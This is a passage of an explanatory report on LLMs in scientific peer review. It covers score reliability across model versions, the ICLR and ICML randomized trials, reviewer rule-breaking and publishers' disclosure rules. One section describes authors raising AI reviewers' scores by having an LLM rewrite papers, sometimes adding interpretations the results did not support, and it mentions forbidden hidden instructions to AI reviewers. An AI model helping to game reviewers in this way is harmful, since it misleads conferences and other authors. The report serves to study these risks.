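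Baumann and colleagues also checked how well scores predicted decisions on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours humans, because area chairs had read the scores before deciding and the human average usually drew on more reviews.

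How generously an LLM scores papers can change from one version to the next. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested twenty models on submissions to ICLR 2027 and found that newer versions could be far harsher. From an earlier to a later version, the share of papers scored on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and by 53 for Gemini.

In another of Guo's comparisons, two versions of Opus ranked 57 papers in a fairly similar order (correlation 0.73), but the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. A conference that set a cut-off for one version could therefore accept a very different share of papers after an update. The models also used little of the scale, giving a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while humans did so in 60 of 72.

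Even a single version of a model can give the same paper different scores. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had LLMs review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. The scores stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers, though Voss treats the 56.5% result as a serious failure. Human decisions vary too. When NeurIPS repeated its two-committee experiment in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues note. Consistency wouldn't prove much either, since a model could achieve it by giving every paper a 3.

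Manipulation is a more serious problem. In July 2026, Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reported that AI feedback lacks diversity and that authors can trick the software into giving higher scores. Baumann and colleagues had found both problems. When they used an LLM to rewrite papers without adding experiments, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, but some of the more substantive ones added interpretations that the results did not support.

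A half-point gain is small but could matter for a borderline paper, and the rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper. Conferences forbid hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but they generally let authors improve their writing with AI, so this method may not break any rules. It worked on all three models that Baumann and colleagues used as reviewers. Human reviewers have biases too, but these differ from person to person, so an author can't count on one rewrite to appeal to a whole panel.

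## What happened when conferences tried such measures?

Zou wanted LLMs to support reviewers without replacing them, and reviewers to disclose any use. ICLR tested one supporting role in the randomized trial that was still running when his commentary appeared. In 2026, ICML also used random assignment, to compare a ban on LLMs with limited use. Several publishers now have disclosure rules, but nobody seems to have tested those rules in a randomized trial.

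### Advice for reviewers at ICLR 2025

The LLM system at ICLR gave feedback on newly posted reviews and did not review papers itself. It suggested changes to vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar and colleagues designed it to improve the reviewer's existing points without adding new ones.

The system used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two copies each read the paper and the review and drafted suggestions. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed anything inaccurate, unclear or nitpicking, and a fifth matched each remaining suggestion to the comment it concerned. Four automatic tests then checked that the suggestions were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the comment, and had the right format. If a set of suggestions failed twice, the reviewer received nothing. None of the tests checked whether a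 suggestion was right about the paper, so accuracy depended on the fourth copy.

Reviewers saw the advice about an hour after posting their reviews, in a comment visible only to them and the program chairs. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive advice. This selected 22,467 reviews for advice and left 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received advice, usually three or four suggestions. For most of the rest, the system found nothing to improve.

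Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received advice, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the advice, because it excludes reviews that were selected for advice but needed none, while similar reviews remain in the control group. Counting all the selected reviews, the update rate is at least 22.4%, still more than double the control rate.

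The table compares all selected reviews with the control group. For acceptance, it compares papers that had at least one selected review with papers that had none.

| Outcome | Control | Selected for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review before the rebuttal | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply | 110 words | 116 words |
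| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The rebuttals were 6% longer, and the difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. The lack of a clear effect on acceptance is reassuring, because a system meant to clarify reviews should not make acceptance more or less likely.

The control group received no reminder to reread their reviews, so some reviewers who got advice might have made edits just because they were reminded. But the advice clearly had some influence too. According to an LLM that compared the versions, 89% of the updated reviews adopted at least one suggestion. Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the nearly 70,000 suggestions.

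Reviewers used the advice differently in two of the published examples. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of LLMs. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 and a particular dataset instead. Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The system offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer questions written by an LLM.

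### Did the advice make reviews better?

Two AI researchers compared the original and updated versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar wrote in their summary for the conference, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, that the advice "improved review quality in 89% of the cases".

That is too broad, because the 100 pairs came only from updated reviews whose writers had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The result doesn't cover reviewers who adopted little of the advice, or the nearly three-quarters of recipients who didn't update their reviews at all. The judges also saw no updates from the control group, and reviewers who return to a review without advice may improve it too. Showing the judges random reviews from both groups would have been a stronger test.

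Length is also a weak measure of quality. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators rated reviews higher when researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information. The updated ICLR reviews were 80 words longer on average, which may partly explain why the judges preferred them.

Thakkar and colleagues interpreted the longer rebuttals as a sign that authors were more engaged. Authors may write more when a criticism is clear enough to answer, but also when the reviewer has asked for more, and a longer rebuttal is extra work for everyone involved.

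For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (2026), Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers about the system and found both opportunities and tensions. Kim and colleagues summarise the tension as saving time versus concerns about fairness and accountability.

The trial shows that many reviewers will act on optional advice from an LLM, and that the advice makes reviews and discussions slightly longer. It provides weaker evidence that the typical review improved.

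### A ban and limited use at ICML 2026

In 2025, ICML prohibited reviewers from using LLMs. For 2026, when it received 24,661 papers, it introduced two policies. One kept the ban, and the other allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand a paper and related work, and to polish their own writing, provided the tool protected the paper's confidentiality. Even under the second policy, reviewers could not ask an LLM to judge a paper's quality, find its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.

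Authors could insist on the ban and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Reviewers were more open to LLMs. Of them, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use, and the rest accepted either.

Kim, Deng and colleagues compared the policies in two ways. First, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% of them to the ban. The results for these papers and the remaining 90% were:

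| Outcome | Moved to the ban | Open to limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Reviews were about 7% longer for papers that allowed limited AI use in review, and area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved that difference.

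This comparison probably understates the policies' effect, because some reviewers of the papers open to limited use were under the ban. To avoid that problem in the second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either, then looked at 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. Reviews under limited use were 199 characters longer on average. Scores differed by 0.002 points, and area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

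These results compare reviews written under different rules, which reviewers did not always follow. In the sample Kim and colleagues ran through Pangram, the share of reviews classed as human-written was only 13 percentage points higher under the ban. If the policies changed only that many reviews, LLM use could have shifted the score of each by half a point without showing up in the trial's results. If the difference in use was larger, as the survey after the conference suggests, any effect on scores must have been much smaller.

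The trial also didn't measure whether reviews were accurate or whether different reviewers raised the same points. Its results give conferences little reason to fear that limited use of AI will distort decisions, but they don't show whether it makes reviews more alike.

### How reviewers broke the rules

The survey had 1,486 respondents. As already noted, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Looser rules did not solve the problem, since 36.5% of reviewers under the limited-use policy reported at least one forbidden use:

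- 24.2% had an LLM brainstorm feedback, questions or unusual cases to consider
- 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review
- 14.8% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

Another 40.7% used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor forbade. Zou considers such checking one of AI's strengths, so it was among the uses that most needed a rule. The policy also didn't specify whether reviewers could have an LLM expand notes into full text, as 22.8% did.

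The respondents were a small and probably conscientious minority. Of the reviewers who answered, 41% had received the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this difference barely changed the results.

Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One felt they did not "completely own" their review. The conference detected some violations of the ban and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible.

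The rules kept some reviewers from using an LLM. Of the non-users who explained why, 61.7% said they were following the policy. Among reviewers who had used one, 76.3% said they spent less time and 76.2% said their reviews were better. The trial found little sign of better reviews, so the time saved may be the more genuine benefit.

Area chairs had no specific guidance on LLMs, and 46.9% of those who answered used one. Nearly half of the users who described their work had an LLM synthesise the reviewers' views. Zou proposes that people make the decisions, but an area chair who relies on an LLM's summary to make a recommendation may miss a disagreement that the summary played down.

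### What must reviewers disclose?

Publishers agree that reviewers must not let an LLM judge a paper for them, but their rules differ on what reviewers may show to an LLM and what they must disclose.

Elsevier has the simplest disclosure rule. Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that reviewers should name the tool, state why they used it, and take responsibility for the review. They don't need to mention basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation.

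Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts uses of AI by risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) classes polishing a text as low-risk "green", help with interpretation as "amber", and delegating a review to an LLM as "red", which is forbidden. The publisher tells reviewers to disclose AI use, but for green uses it says only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", so a reviewer who has polished a few sentences may be unsure whether they must disclose it. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* also warns against running an unpublished manuscript through an AI detector that might store it or train on it.

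ACL Rolling Review organises reviewing for computational linguistics conferences. Its *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* require authors to disclose their use of generative AI but do not state the same requirement for reviewers. They do discourage reviewers from submitting text that sounds like ChatGPT, and cite the link Liang and colleagues found between AI text and late reviews.

PREreview, a website for reviews of papers posted before journal publication, goes further by telling readers about AI use. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, says a review whose writer declares AI use will carry an "AI-supported review" label and will not appear on the writer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. PREreview exempts light copyediting so that the label doesn't create bias against people who are not writing in their preferred language.

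ICLR, which did not require disclosure in 2025, now has the most demanding rule of these venues. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to submit their own original assessment and everything they typed into the LLM. The organisers can then check whether the content of the final review differs substantially from that assessment. Penalties for misrepresentation include rejection of the reviewer's own papers.

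| Venue | May reviewers show the manuscript to an LLM? | What must they disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | No, not even part of it | The tool and its purpose, except for basic language checks |
| Springer Nature | Sometimes, in a secure or approved tool | AI use, with no clear exemption |
| ACL Rolling Review | Only in a tool that preserves privacy | Nothing stated for reviewers |
| PREreview | Never a whole paper | Help with ideas or structure, or with the language of a whole review |
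| ICLR | Not stated in the policy | Any writing or editing help, with the original text and LLM exchanges |

Some venues ban LLMs altogether. The *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* of ISCA, a computer architecture conference, forbid any help from LLMs because even a draft review can reveal a paper's contents.

There seems to be no published figure for how often reviewers comply with disclosure rules. Sansing mentions finding reviews on PREreview that appeared to involve undeclared AI, but gives no number. For other workplaces, Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which over half of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

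The rules may also discourage honesty. A PREreview user who declares AI help loses credit for the review, and an ICLR reviewer who does so has to submit extra text for others to inspect. Reviewers who don't disclose their AI use avoid these consequences unless the organisers become suspicious. Elsevier's short statement is much less of a burden for reviewers, but it gives editors little to check.

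### The dispute over enforcement

The ICML survey asked whether people would want a different policy if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who wrote an answer, only 29 said they would, and those 29 disagreed about how the policy should change.

Some favoured a complete ban, arguing that reviewers allowed to use an LLM for one task will gradually use it for others, so a ban is the only clear rule. The survey offers some support, since more than a third of reviewers under limited use also used an LLM for forbidden tasks, while fewer than a quarter of those under the ban used one at all. But many reviewers had chosen their policy, so the groups may have differed from the start. A ban also forbids uses that the trial gave little reason to worry about, such as polishing a text.

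Others wanted to permit LLMs broadly and hold reviewers accountable for the quality of their reviews. They argued that unenforceable rules mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Under this approach, nobody has to prove who wrote a sentence, which is difficult even with good detectors. But someone must judge the reviews, and area chairs at ICML tended to rate longer ones more highly. The approach would also do little about homogenisation, which doesn't show in a single review.

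A third suggestion, from several respondents, was that conferences supply an LLM themselves and record its use. Reviewers would have equal access, authors' unpublished work would be better protected, and organisers could see what reviewers had asked. NeurIPS was exploring such tools in 2026, and Elsevier says it is working on AI features for its own editorial systems. A conference could limit its tool to approved tasks, much as ICLR's system commented only on existing reviews. But reviewers could still use another chatbot in private. If everyone did use the same tool, their reviews might also become more alike.

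Kim and colleagues recommend clearer guidance, better incentives and lighter workloads rather than strict rules that a conference can't enforce. They also suggest a form on which reviewers could disclose, without stigma, how they used an LLM. Zou made similar proposals in 2024, but Kim and colleagues pay more attention to why reviewers break the rules.

### Zou's position in 2026

Zou still called for disclosure in a March 2026 interview with Stanford HAI, *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*. He said scientists should state which AI tools they used and exactly how AI was involved in their research, writing and reviewing. He still wanted people to make the final editorial decisions because AI is weak at judging novelty and significance. He also said he had AI criticise his papers before he submitted them.

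He was more confident about the ICLR trial than its evidence allows, saying that it had shown an improvement in review quality.

Zou also helped to organise Agents for Science, a conference where AI systems led the research and reviewed it. The organisers published the papers and reviews so that scientists could study them. The conference received more than 300 submissions from 28 countries. Zou said that a Nobel laureate in economics had independently assessed one of the papers and called it "technically very well done".

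That is one expert's opinion of one paper, and it concerns technical quality, which Zou already thought was a strength of AI. The public collection of reviews may be more useful, because other researchers can check the AI reviewers' judgements against their own. Zou planned to hold more such conferences to gather evidence and develop norms for using AI in science.
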